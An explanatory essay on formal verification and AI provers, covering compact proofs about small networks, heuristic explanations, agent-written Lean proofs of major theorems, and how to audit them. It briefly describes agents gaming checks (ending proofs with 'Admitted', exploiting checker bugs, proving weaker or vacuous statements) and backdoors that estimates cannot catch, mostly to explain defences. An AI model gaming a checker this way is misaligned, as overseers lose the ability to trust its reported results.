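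One of the earlier explanations gave a bound of 0 for all 100 networks. Its supporters had tested it by altering parts of a network and watching the output, but the same tests gave similar results on a network the explanation could not fit. The proofs were therefore a stricter test in this case. Wu and colleagues point out that a bound of 0 is still weak evidence against an explanation, because whoever turns the explanation into a program may have made needlessly pessimistic choices.

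Yip, Agrawal, Chan and Gross studied a network that does addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2, and Gross described the result to Filan. The network places numbers on circles, and each of its ReLU units supplies one box in an approximation of the area under a curve that repeats once per turn. Starting at a different point on the circle leaves the area unchanged, so all the answers reduce to one case, and C only has to show that the approximate area is positive. The work grows roughly with the number of weights plus the number of inputs, whereas brute force multiplies the two. But the bounds were loose, because nobody understood why the boxes' errors cancel as well as they do.

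In early 2025 Gross was also advising a project on small language models. It used a *crosscoder*, a second network that redescribes the activity in all the model's layers as a combination of a few active *features*. The project aimed to find where features interact, because the crosscoder's explanation is incomplete there. C would examine pairs of features instead of every input. Gross thought the guarantee would almost certainly be empty, and he had not yet worked out whether C would do less work than brute force.

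### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the Max-of-4 work, concluded from it that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published alongside the 2024 paper, argues that proof is too strict a standard because it is hard to prove that something has *no* structure. For example, mathematicians expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros but have not proved it.

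A *heuristic explanation* assumes there is no structure until someone points some out. It combines the patterns found so far into a best guess, which later discoveries may change. For Max-of-4, ARC followed the outline of the cubic proof but estimated the error terms instead of bounding them, and its results were much closer to the networks' true accuracy.

To compare explanations, ARC counts surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a single coin toss:

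```
total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise left over
```

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, which outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. With no explanation, that is as surprising as 256 coin tosses all landing heads, which amounts to 256 bits of surprise. Noting that the last gate is an OR takes one bit. An OR outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, so the explanation and the remaining surprise now total about 107 bits. The lower half of the circuit also computes the opposite of the upper half. Describing this takes 23 bits, including the one for the OR gate, and leaves no surprise, because a statement or its opposite is always true.

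ARC is right that worst-case bounds break down quickly, as the Max-of-4 results support. However, an estimate cannot replace a guarantee where someone may have hidden a backdoor in a network, because the estimate does not account for the backdoor until someone finds the trigger. ARC hopes to deal with this by searching for structure while the network trains, but this would still not give the certain bound that Dalrymple and colleagues require at level 9 of their scale.

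Gross would prove what he can about the structured parts of a network and use estimates or random sampling for the rest. He began with proofs because mathematicians have long agreed on what counts as a proof and how to combine proofs.

### Proving the model or proving its output

Ordinary testing is hard to beat for measuring average accuracy alone. Ten thousand random inputs would estimate a Max-of-4 network's accuracy to within about a tenth of a percentage point, with a tiny fraction of the computation brute force needs. Proofs are supposed to cover rare failures as well, but the cubic guarantee of 95.3 per cent allows about 790,000 wrong answers, which could include all the dangerous inputs. The networks actually make about 13,000 errors.

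Gross answers that C already splits the inputs into cases, so a user can give the dangerous cases more weight or require that none fail. He concedes that the bounds might then be much worse.

He doubts that anyone will get compact proofs about large deployed models that haven't been retrained to be easier to interpret. "I don't think that's going to happen," he told Filan. The exception would be a proof that runs the model on nearly every input and merges a few that are almost identical. Where the stakes justify changing the model, he sees no fundamental obstacle but expects the work to be very difficult.

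For guarantees about behaviour, Gross would rather prove properties of what a model produces. A general-purpose model could write a small program for a critical task, and people would verify the program and deploy it without the model. Software verification already has methods for this, and Gross was founding a company to automate them. A proof about ordinary code can also establish more than it appears to. If a browser provably never prints a page unless the user clicks "print", then no attacker can run arbitrary code in it, since such code could print without a click.

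Filan objected that airliners still have pilots and airports still have controllers, presumably because nobody can write simple programs that do those jobs as well as people do. Gross accepted that some critical tasks may need a complicated system. For those, he would first simplify the system and then have an AI write a new one that uses the same principles but is easier to verify.

Both have a point about the corridor robot. An AI could write the controller, and a proof assistant could check it. But no one can write a short program that recognises cell 9 in a photograph, so a guarantee that depends on the camera needs a theorem about a network. The easiest solution might be to put a magnetic strip on the floor of cell 8 and have the controller stop there, whatever the camera network outputs.

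### Short proofs as a measure of understanding

Gross started out wanting proofs and came to value them mainly as a way to grade explanations. He told Filan that whenever he got stuck shortening a proof, he found something about the network that he had not understood. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also recommends the method for scoring how accurate and how simple an explanation is, whatever technique produced it.

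The Max-of-4 data partly support this. Among subcubic proofs that treat the attention scores as a single pattern, bounds were stronger for networks whose scores came closer to that pattern. In the group with the clearest trend, this closeness accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in the bounds. Across all 102 strategies, however, proofs that used more understanding gave weaker bounds, because they were also shorter. A fair comparison has to hold either proof length or the bound fixed.

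Proofs are also harder to game than some other tests. *Causal scrubbing* checks an explanation by scrambling everything it treats as irrelevant and seeing whether the network still behaves the same way. An "explanation" that consists of the entire network passes this test perfectly, but it would score badly as a compact proof because C would have to run the whole network on every input.

But the measure has a serious weakness. Gross says essentially all the work in these proofs goes into bounding the difference between the real network and the idealised one. A long proof may therefore reflect noisy weights more than a poor grasp of the algorithm. He admits that existing interpretability research looks "horrible" by this standard, though he thinks it does a decent job of discovering how networks can perform interesting tasks.

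The measure could become more useful as AI systems take over interpretability research. When one model explains another, people have little way to tell whether the explanation is right, but they could ask for a short proof with a tight bound. Search time does not count towards a proof's length, so an AI could search for as long as necessary, though searching will not help if no short proof exists. Gross says such proofs would have to be machine-checkable, so pen and paper would no longer be enough and somebody would have to state Q in a proof assistant.

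## What AI provers do and what they leave to people

Once someone has stated a theorem such as Q in a proof assistant, an *AI prover* can try to prove it. In 2024 the best provers solved olympiad problems. By late 2026 they had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem and the longest proof in mathematics, and had proved thousands of lemmas used to verify concurrent software.

### Draft, check, repair

Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, describe Aria, a prover that consists of little more than a loop around Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent. Aria works on one lemma at a time:

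1. The agent reads the file that contains the lemma, including the definitions and earlier lemmas it may use.
2. It writes a complete proof into the file.
3. Rocq checks the proof. If the check fails, the agent receives the failing step, the error message and the goal that is still open.
4. The agent revises the proof and tries again, up to 30 times.

Suppose an agent working in Lean drafts the earlier proof about `plusR` and forgets the arrow in the last line. Lean would report this unsolved goal:

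```
plusR 0 n + 1 = plusR 0 (plusR 0 n) + 1
```

From this goal the model can tell that it rewrote in the wrong direction.

An agent can also cheat, for example by ending an unfinished proof with Rocq's `Admitted` command, which lets other proofs use the statement as if it were proved. Aria blocks this command and any new axioms, checks that the agent has not altered or deleted the lemma, and stops tactics that run for ever.

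Earlier provers were specialised models that developers trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each completed proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), an MIT master's thesis, reviews their history. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof searched a tree of possible tactics, using a neural network to estimate which branches were promising. Together with a geometry system, it reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Open models such as DeepSeek-Prover-V2 followed.

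Aria instead uses Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose model with no special training in Rocq. *ProofCoder* (2026) takes a similar approach, letting a model choose freely between planning, writing tactics and querying Rocq. It outperformed the previous best agent for verifying software in Rocq.

### Fermat's Last Theorem and the finite simple groups

A long proof does not fit into one agent's working memory. In Anthropic's first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The successful attempt, in August 2026, used Prove2Me, a platform built at Columbia University by DAPLab, which describes it as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs (DAPLab, 2026).

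To prove a theorem A, an agent can state two lemmas B and C, prove that they imply A, and leave B and C for other agents to prove. Each agent needs only its own statement and the ones it uses, so dozens can work in parallel. Prove2Me checks each proof separately, so a final check also had to confirm that no lemma depended on itself.

Agents may waste days trying to prove a false statement, so other agents usually checked a statement before anyone worked on it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* records that one reviewing agent passed a false lemma on the last day. Another agent caught the error by calculating a case that the reviewer had only argued about.

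The finished proof uses 29,511 theorems. Anthropic reports that the agents produced about six billion tokens of output, or roughly 200,000 per theorem. During the run, people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem to be proved and occasionally commented on priorities, for example asking for a theorem of Mazur's to be "done soon".

Earlier human work contributed much more. The agents built on mathlib, followed a published exposition of Wiles's proof, and adapted 106 files from two existing formalization projects. Kevin Buzzard, who started one of those projects, reviewed the AI-written proof and judged such work robust enough for others to build on.

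People had a larger role in formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, producing about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

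The agents started from a blueprint that Axiom gave them. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, 26 for engineering and eight for mathematics, with some credited for both. The project also had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where one published argument was flawed and the Lean proof uses a different one.

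The classification project had more to specify than the Fermat project. Mathlib already had a statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, but stating the classification requires defining 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones. A safety theorem about the corridor robot also needs new definitions, and it has no published proof for agents to follow.

### Generating the specification automatically

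For some software tasks, a program can generate the specification. *lf-lean* is Theorem Labs' translation of all 1,276 statements in the textbook *Logical Foundations* from Rocq to Lean. Its developers defined once what counts as a correct translation, and a tool called rocq-dove turned that definition into a separate theorem for each statement, so nobody had to write 1,276 specifications by hand.

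An AI agent translates a statement from Rocq into Lean. Another tool imports the translation back into Rocq, so that both versions are in the same system. The agent must then prove a theorem, generated by rocq-dove, that the two versions are equivalent. A grader checks that the proof is valid, proves exactly that theorem and makes no unsupported assumptions. If any check fails, the agent tries again.

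Equality is too strict a test of equivalence, because Rocq treats identical definitions of a type in two files as different types. The usual alternative is *isomorphism*, which requires a function in each direction such that applying one and then the other returns the original value. This is too loose for statements, because any two true statements are isomorphic, so `0 = 0` would count as a translation of the corridor theorem. The tool therefore also requires the parts to correspond, so the translation of an equation must be built from the translations of its two sides.

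AI translated 1,237 statements (97 per cent) without help. Of the other 39, six were very hard and were holding up the rest. People solved those six in about 15 hours, or two person-days, and the models finished the remaining 33. Theorem Labs estimates that doing everything by hand would have taken 2.75 person-years. But the two person-days don't include the work of building rocq-dove.

The models also needed the work divided into small pieces. Some statements depend on as many as 61 others, and no model succeeded when it attempted more than nine dependencies at once. The developers therefore supplied the dependencies already translated and verified, so the models handled only one new statement at a time. The proofs came to about 215,000 lines for 6,000 lines of Rocq. That ratio of about 36 to 1 is within Gross's range for traditional verification.

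The source was a textbook, and Theorem Labs concedes that textbook problems are not real-world software engineering. The book is also public, so the models had probably seen it in training. A more basic limit is that the translation is checked only against the original. The same method could show that a faster version of the robot's controller behaves exactly like the old one, but not that the old one was safe.

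### Success rates on verified programs

*Vericoding* means having AI write both a program and its proof from a formal specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collects 12,504 specifications. One is for a function that adds two numbers written as lists of binary digits. The result must contain only zeros and ones, and its value must equal the sum of the inputs' values. The model may change its program to make the proof easier.

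When the benchmark came out in September 2025, off-the-shelf models solved 27 per cent of the Lean tasks, 44 per cent of the Verus tasks and 82 per cent of the Dafny tasks. Yao later tested newer models on 423 of the Lean tasks. He first switched reasoning off and used the original set-up, in which the model saw only its previous attempt and the resulting errors. He then built an agent that could reason before answering, remember all its attempts and search mathlib. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4, including those for the hardest group, the 62 tasks on arithmetic with large numbers.

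| Set-up | Model calls per task | Large-number tasks solved | All tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 9.7% | 24.6% |
| Agent | 10 | 19.4% | 60.3% |
| Agent | 50 | 87.1% | 95.0% |

The same model went from solving a quarter of the tasks to solving nearly all of them. Yao warns that the tasks may have entered GPT-5.4's training data, but this cannot explain the differences between the rows. Having a coordinating agent divide the work among sub-agents did not help here, because switching between agents interrupted progress on the hardest tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 88.2 per cent of the tasks that way. Dividing the work seems to help only when a goal is too large for one agent.

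*Agentic Proving for Program Verification* reports near-perfect results on the error-free tasks in two smaller Lean benchmarks, Clever and Verina. The agents also found errors in the benchmarks' specifications and programs, and in several cases proved a corrected version. A failed proof can reveal that a program does not meet its specification, but failed proofs won't help find specifications that are too weak, because those are easier to prove.

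Aria has proved harder theorems. Iris is a Rocq framework that extends separation logic to concurrent programs, and proving a single lemma can take an expert hours or days. Aria proved all 4,257 lemmas in Iris's four core modules and another 217 about Rust's standard libraries. It also proved all 318 theorems in a library on regular languages, where earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight.

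### The argument that proof-writing is obsolete

Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, concluded in September, "No longer do you need to write Lean code". The argument is that AI provers can find the proofs and the checker rejects any wrong ones, so people would only need to specify what they want. Bursuc and colleagues also imagine this future.

The evidence for the first premise is strong. Even on Lean's public leaderboard, where the organisers hoped most problems would be out of reach of public models at launch, the Axiom Prover led with 264 solutions in September. But a safety project differs from these tests in several ways.

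Verification projects differ from mathlib partly because they have their own definitions. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) tested models on 500 proof obligations from Lean verification projects. Provers tuned to mathlib did poorly, and success fell as proofs depended on more of the surrounding code. By July, Aria had proved every lemma it attempted in Iris, which has little in common with mathlib.

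Aria's result largely resolves the objection for published libraries. A private library could still be harder, because Iris has been public since 2015 and the model may have seen its proofs. Experts had already chosen the lemmas and imported everything the proofs needed. Someone starting a new library must work out which lemmas to state, and some of them may be false.

AI has also become good at finding invariants, at least in small programs. DafnyBench tests whether a model can restore invariants and other hints that have been removed from verified programs. The best model solved 68 per cent of the tasks when the benchmark came out. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports a later test in which the best single model solved about 89 per cent and all the models combined solved 96 per cent. These results are little evidence that AI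 can find invariants like seL4's, which proofs throughout the kernel relied on.

A correct invariant can still be hard to prove in the form a tool gives it. *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026) gives the example of a Linux function that converts hexadecimal text to binary. The verification tool turned the function's loop invariant into a long formula about memory and overflow, which even the best proving agents struggled to prove. Restating the invariant as a lemma about the program's variables made the proof much easier. People have traditionally supplied such lemmas, but the paper proposes a way to automate this too.

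Proofs also need maintenance, since teams often revise their definitions to correct mistakes or keep up with new code. An AI prover can write a new proof after each change, so it matters less whether anyone can read the old one. Reusing a proof in other work is harder. The Fermat proof, for instance, is not yet in a form suitable for mathlib. AI can produce reusable work when people make that the aim. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, released in November 2026, turns a 7,500-page reference on algebraic geometry into a library of 16 million lines that other proofs can import.

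Cost is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. Yao's agent cost about 15 cents per task with ten calls to GPT-5.4, assuming ideal caching of repeated text, so 10,000 attempts would cost about $1,500, though hard goals need many more calls. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) warns that verifying a program costs more than mathematics benchmarks suggest, because even its critical parts involve many goals and each revision creates new ones. Still, seL4's original proof took about 20 person-years, so AI would probably be cheaper even if the $1,500 estimate were far too low.

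The second premise, that the checker rejects wrong proofs, depends on the tools working properly. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean display a bogus proof as checked, and Xena advises testing AI-generated Lean before treating it as evidence. Tool failures can also stop the work. Aria's agent is not allowed to compile the project itself, because a wrong command can leave outdated files that make every later attempt fail until a person deletes them. Its designers had to know Rocq's build system well to foresee this.

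Even if both premises hold, writing a good specification takes some knowledge of how a prover might satisfy it. Yao shows part of an attempt by Claude Opus 4.7 at a binary addition task. The model's program converted both inputs to ordinary numbers, added them with Lean's built-in addition and converted the result back. A working version would meet the specification but be useless to someone who wanted an algorithm that works on the digits directly.

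The argument is therefore right that people rarely need to write proofs line by line, but wrong that they only need to write specifications. They also choose definitions and lemmas, set up the tools and decide what the agents should work on.

### How experts work with AI provers

In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a verification researcher who had recently taught himself Lean calls proof assistants "notoriously difficult to use". AI removes much of this difficulty, and experts now spend more time directing agents. F*'s *Rubrics, Templates, and Audits* describes three techniques that experienced users of the language have found effective.

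A *rubric* is a list of criteria for judging an agent's work. For the corridor robot, it might require that the proof use the model in which the wheels can slip, add no axioms and state the invariant as a separate lemma. A *template* guides the agent towards a good solution. It could be a file that defines the robot's state and possible moves and leaves gaps for the proofs. An *audit* checks that the result matches what people intended. An auditor could remove the controller's rule for cell 9 and check that the proof then fails.

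To write a useful rubric, experts use the same knowledge of modular design that they once used to write proofs. This is evidence that their expertise still matters, but it comes from experts describing their own practice. Controlled studies are scarce, and the seven-person trial by Collins and colleagues predates today's provers.

The skills that have lost the most value are choosing tactics, remembering the names of library lemmas, repairing broken proofs and moving proofs between systems. Filling in invariants for small programs is also losing value. AI now does all of these quickly, and the checker catches most mistakes.

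Choosing definitions and dividing a large theorem into true, manageable lemmas have become more valuable because dozens of agents can now work from one good plan. Building the software that runs and restricts those agents has also become more valuable, which helps explain why engineers outnumbered mathematicians on the finite-groups project. AI is starting to take over parts of this work too. In the Fermat project, agents wrote the intermediate statements and reviewed one another's, while people set priorities and stated the final theorem.

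## Judging what a machine-written proof establishes

Hardly anyone will read all 13 million lines of the AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. People who want to rely on such a proof have to audit it instead, by working out what the theorem means and deciding whether to trust the programs that checked it. An auditor must be able to read statements and definitions closely, but doesn't need to be able to write the proof.

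The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may mislead the user or exploit a bug. It treats unreviewed AI-written proofs as malicious. This is mainly a precaution. Joachim Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to.

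### Buzzard's four questions

In November 2026 Kevin Buzzard proposed on the Xena blog that people ask four questions about a Lean repository, especially an AI-generated one:

1. Does the theorem in Lean match the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that theorem as stated?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

His example for the first question is a misstatement of Fermat's Last Theorem, essentially this one:

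```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n > 2 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

The statement is false, though it looks right. In Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the statement because defining it does not assert that it is true. Requiring `x` and `y` to be positive fixes it.

Anyone who tried to prove the theorem would notice this mistake, but a statement that is too weak can be proved without the error being noticed. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built such a statement from Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Instead of requiring the two primes to add up to the even number, he required their sum minus the even number to equal 0. Lean's subtraction on natural numbers returns 0 when the result would be negative, so 3 + 3 − 20 counts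 as 0 and the primes 3 and 3 are accepted for 20. The same pair works for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks accepted the proof, although the pair gives the wrong sum for 999,997 of the 999,998 numbers he tested.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its models. About 290 come with Lean code, but in about 38 of those the code omits the paper's main theorem. Lean therefore verifies the main result of at most about 250 papers, roughly a third of the release. OpenAI never claimed that Lean verified more, and Buzzard's impression is that some of the formalizations were unfinished when OpenAI published them.

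Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard considers that result impressive too, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with checked code would believe Lean had confirmed the whole conjecture. Buzzard had no reason to think the other repositories would fail his tests, but for many of them, nobody had yet run all the tests.

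Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies all four questions to a smaller release, the 26 Lean files behind the pages of an AI-written website. Six kernels accepted every file, but AI agents comparing the pages with the files found 13 statements that claimed more than the files proved and 20 other mismatches that still needed attention. Most of those 20 were gaps in the model, where the file proved something exact about its own definition but the page discussed the real thing that the definition stood for.

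Even a perfect match with the informal statement may not settle the matter. OpenAI also proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. According to Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, the proof seems to qualify for a million-dollar prize, but only through a controversial loophole in the rules, even though experts wrote them.

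### Thousands of lines behind one statement

A Lean theorem may be five lines long and still take weeks to understand, because each name in it refers to a definition that refers to others. Readers can usually trust the definitions in mathlib, which experts have reviewed, but have to read any other definitions themselves.

Axiom's theorem on the finite simple groups is an extreme case. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-written Lean. About 5,600 of these contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means, including those of most of the 26 exceptional groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all these definitions. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines on top of mathlib.

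Buzzard thinks the best evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly is that Axiom proved it. If a definition described the wrong group, the list would probably omit a real group, and the theorem would be false. This reasoning works because the classification is exact, so almost any error would make it false. The same reasoning supports safety theorems much less, because an error in the definition of "safe" often makes the property easier to satisfy and therefore easier to prove.

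### Compiling the code and listing its axioms

Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Fermat proof. He put the code in a sandbox, since AI-written code could in theory delete his files, and tried to compile it, but his computer soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could not say anything about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled on it. A regulator in his position would do better to rent a machine itself, because a company that wanted to cheat could make its own machine report success even if the proof had failed to compile.

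Code can also stop compiling when Lean changes. Two of the 26 website files failed under Lean 4.36.0, and only one of the 25 sets of instructions for checking them specified a Lean version.

Code that compiles may still not prove the theorem. The author may have left a gap with the keyword `sorry`, added an axiom, or redefined a familiar symbol so that the statement looks right but means something else. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on. Ordinary Lean mathematics uses three standard axioms (`propext`, `Quot.sound` and `Classical.choice`), so the auditor looks for any others. The list can change without any edit to the file. Under Lean 4.36.0, eight theorems on the website began to depend on `Classical.choice` because Lean found a different proof of a routine fact about numbers, although the theorems' meaning did not change.

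The list does not include hypotheses. A course lecture from VIASM (2026), a mathematics institute in Hanoi, warns that a proof without `sorry` can still rest on assumptions. If no object satisfies a theorem's hypotheses, the theorem holds vacuously.

The check marks in Lean's editor are enough for everyday work, but for proofs that may be malicious, the Lean reference recommends a tool called comparator. The auditor puts the intended statement in a separate file, and comparator checks that the submitted code proves exactly that statement using only the permitted axioms. The display bug that Trail of Bits found was in how Lean handles text, not in the kernel.

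### The kernel bug of July 2026

Buzzard's fourth question concerns errors like the one behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. De Moura explains that the kernel had left out a type check. To process a nested inductive type, the kernel builds a simpler helper type. Some of the original type's arguments were missing from the helper type, so the kernel never checked their types. An earlier stage of Lean normally catches arguments of the wrong type, but the kernel is supposed to be safe without it.

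The outside checker nanoda did examine those arguments. But it didn't check a type name in another kind of expression, and the false proof put an expression of that kind in a place that Lean's kernel didn't check. Kumar believes the combination was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the AI model he used had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

The repair made the kernel check the missing arguments, and a later change made it confirm that those arguments behave as the theory requires. The developers also added the false proof to a set of tests that all Lean checkers can run. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developer copied that part of the design. Using several checkers therefore helps only to the extent that different people wrote them in different ways.

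### Verified kernels

The Lean developers responded with more checkers and proofs about the checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes `lake check`, a command that exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox. With `--paranoid`, it also runs four additional kernels and a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted.

One of the four, con-leche, is the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof interprets every type as a set and every expression of that type as a member of the set, with `False` as the empty set. It shows that everything con-leche accepts fits this interpretation. Con-leche therefore cannot accept a proof of `False`, because that proof would have to be a member of the empty set. The kernel checks all of mathlib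 in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes 31 per cent fewer instructions than the official kernel.

The proof still assumes that the set theory it uses is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. The result also depends on the official kernel that checked the proof, since an error in the kernel could in principle have let a mistake through. The consistency theorem is itself largely machine-written, so Buzzard's first question applies to its statement too.

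The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also contain a bug. To guard against this, Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust, then used Aeneas to prove that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. The two programs go through different compilers, which are unlikely to share the same bug. Paulson would rather start with a smaller kernel, and Lean's developers are also working on simpler ones.

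When Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, mathematicians and Lean users checked it with con-leche, Breitner's kernel. However, De Moura mentions a project of more than 50 million lines and says the current method of exporting proofs to outside kernels does not scale to that size.

### When a paper and a Lean proof appear together

AI companies often publish a written proof alongside a formal one, but a proof that Lean accepts does not establish that the written argument is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*. One of their examples is the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1, which is never negative when *x* is at least −1 because it equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a "proof" that used (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead, which is wrong because at *x* = 0 it equals −1,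 while the polynomial equals 1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factors.

The loop in which an AI prover drafts and repairs a proof does not reward keeping to the original argument. If that argument is wrong, the prover can succeed only with a different one.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. In one lemma, OpenAI's paper controls *m* derivatives of a function by using *m* + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5 and is therefore weaker. The paper and the Lean code also use different formulas to bound the fluid's pressure, and they prove those bounds by different methods. Bastounis and colleagues do not say that OpenAI's paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem.

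A theorem checked by Lean is often enough for a safety guarantee, even if the written argument differs from the checked proof, because the conclusion matters more than how it was reached. The written argument matters when someone relies on it for another purpose. For example, an engineer might redesign a robot's brakes based on an explanation of why the robot stops in time. If Lean checked a different argument, the new design has no support, even though the theorem about the old design is true.

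Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. They imagine a textbook that defines *n* as the smallest number for which a certain equation has no whole-number solution, and then does easy algebra with 1/(*n* + 1). The algebra is meaningless if no such *n* exists. No algorithm can decide in every case whether it does, even with a machine that solves the halting problem by telling whether any given program ever stops.

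The result is correct but has little bearing on any particular document. Similarly, no general method can decide whether every program halts, but people still prove that individual programs do. Human translators face the same limit. The more useful part of the argument shows how a translator can hide the problem. Mathlib's function `sInf` returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. If an AI translates "the smallest *n*" with `sInf`, the code compiles whether or not such an *n* exists.

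Some researchers are trying to make formal proofs follow written ones. Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, set five conditions that a faithful proof must meet and built a system that searches for proofs that satisfy them. The system exposed gaps in Euclid's arguments in the first three books of the *Elements*. *FaithSieve* (2026) recommends breaking a written proof into small steps and checking each one, because a strong prover can prove the conclusion and still miss an error in the written proof.

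*On Some Problems from the Kourovka Notebook* (2026) works in the opposite direction, from Lean to prose. An AI prover called Aristotle first solved open problems in Lean, and the proofs were then translated into prose so that the people who posed the problems could review them. Bastounis and colleagues object that somebody still has to check the translation. That is true, but Lean has already checked the proof, so a bad translation deprives readers of an explanation but doesn't invalidate the theorem.

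### Hales on Lean's reliability

Hales assesses Lean's reliability by examining its logic. Type theory and the modern axioms of set theory both began as repairs after Russell's paradox, and Werner's translations between the two reassure him. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) has since tightened this connection. It shows that Lean's type theory can prove a statement about natural numbers and sets of them exactly when the statement can be proved in standard set theory with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are very large sets. Someone who trusts that set theory therefore has equally good reason to trust Lean's logic on such statements.

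This is a strong case for the logic, and July's bug does not weaken it, because the fault was in the code. But the case does not extend to what AI systems write in Lean. Hales lists Meta's formalization of large parts of 26 textbooks among the milestones of AI formalization. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who looked at the results. Meta reported formalizing 56 per cent of the target statements in one book, but one of those users, Jack McCarthy, could not find a single accurate one. Other AI systems had done most of the checking that the formal statements matched the originals. These are comments from an online discussion, not a count across all 26 books, but every statement McCarthy rejected had passed Lean's checks.

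The mathematician Benjamin Friedman goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" until he has studied the argument himself. Nobody can study a proof of 13 million lines that way, so an auditor can reasonably rely on several kernels to check the proof and personally scrutinise only the statement, which is short enough to question line by line.

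### An audit of one safety theorem

Suppose a company promises that its corridor robot, travelling at up to five cells per step, will stop within five steps of someone pressing the stop button and then stay still. An AI prover has proved this theorem:

```
import Mathlib

def speed : ℕ → ℕ
  | 0 => 3
  | t + 1 => max 1 (speed t - 1)

noncomputable def stopDelay : ℕ := sInf {t | speed t = 0}

theorem stops_in_time : stopDelay ≤ 5
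```

Here `speed t` is the robot's speed *t* steps after the press, and `stopDelay` is meant to be the number of steps it takes to stop.

The auditor first puts the statement into words as "the delay is at most five steps." This falls short of the promise because it doesn't require the robot to stay still afterwards.

The definitions fix the initial speed at 3, so the theorem does not cover the faster speeds in the promise. The speeds after the press are 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 and so on, because `max 1` keeps the speed from falling below 1. The robot therefore never stops, which leaves the set of stopping times empty. For an empty set `sInf` returns 0, and the theorem is true because 0 is at most 5. Running `#eval speed 5`, which prints 1, would have been enough to show that something was wrong.

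A better version makes the initial speed *v* a variable and avoids default values:

```
def speed (v : ℕ) : ℕ → ℕ
  | 0 => v
  | t + 1 => speed v t - 1

theorem stops_in_time : ∀ v ≤ 5, ∀ t ≥ 5, speed v t = 0
```

The theorem now covers every speed up to 5 and every step from the fifth onwards. If the controller still contained `max 1`, the theorem would be false and the kernel would reject any attempted proof. Subtraction that stops at 0 spoiled the formal statement of Goldbach's conjecture, but it is correct here because a speed that has reached 0 should stay there.

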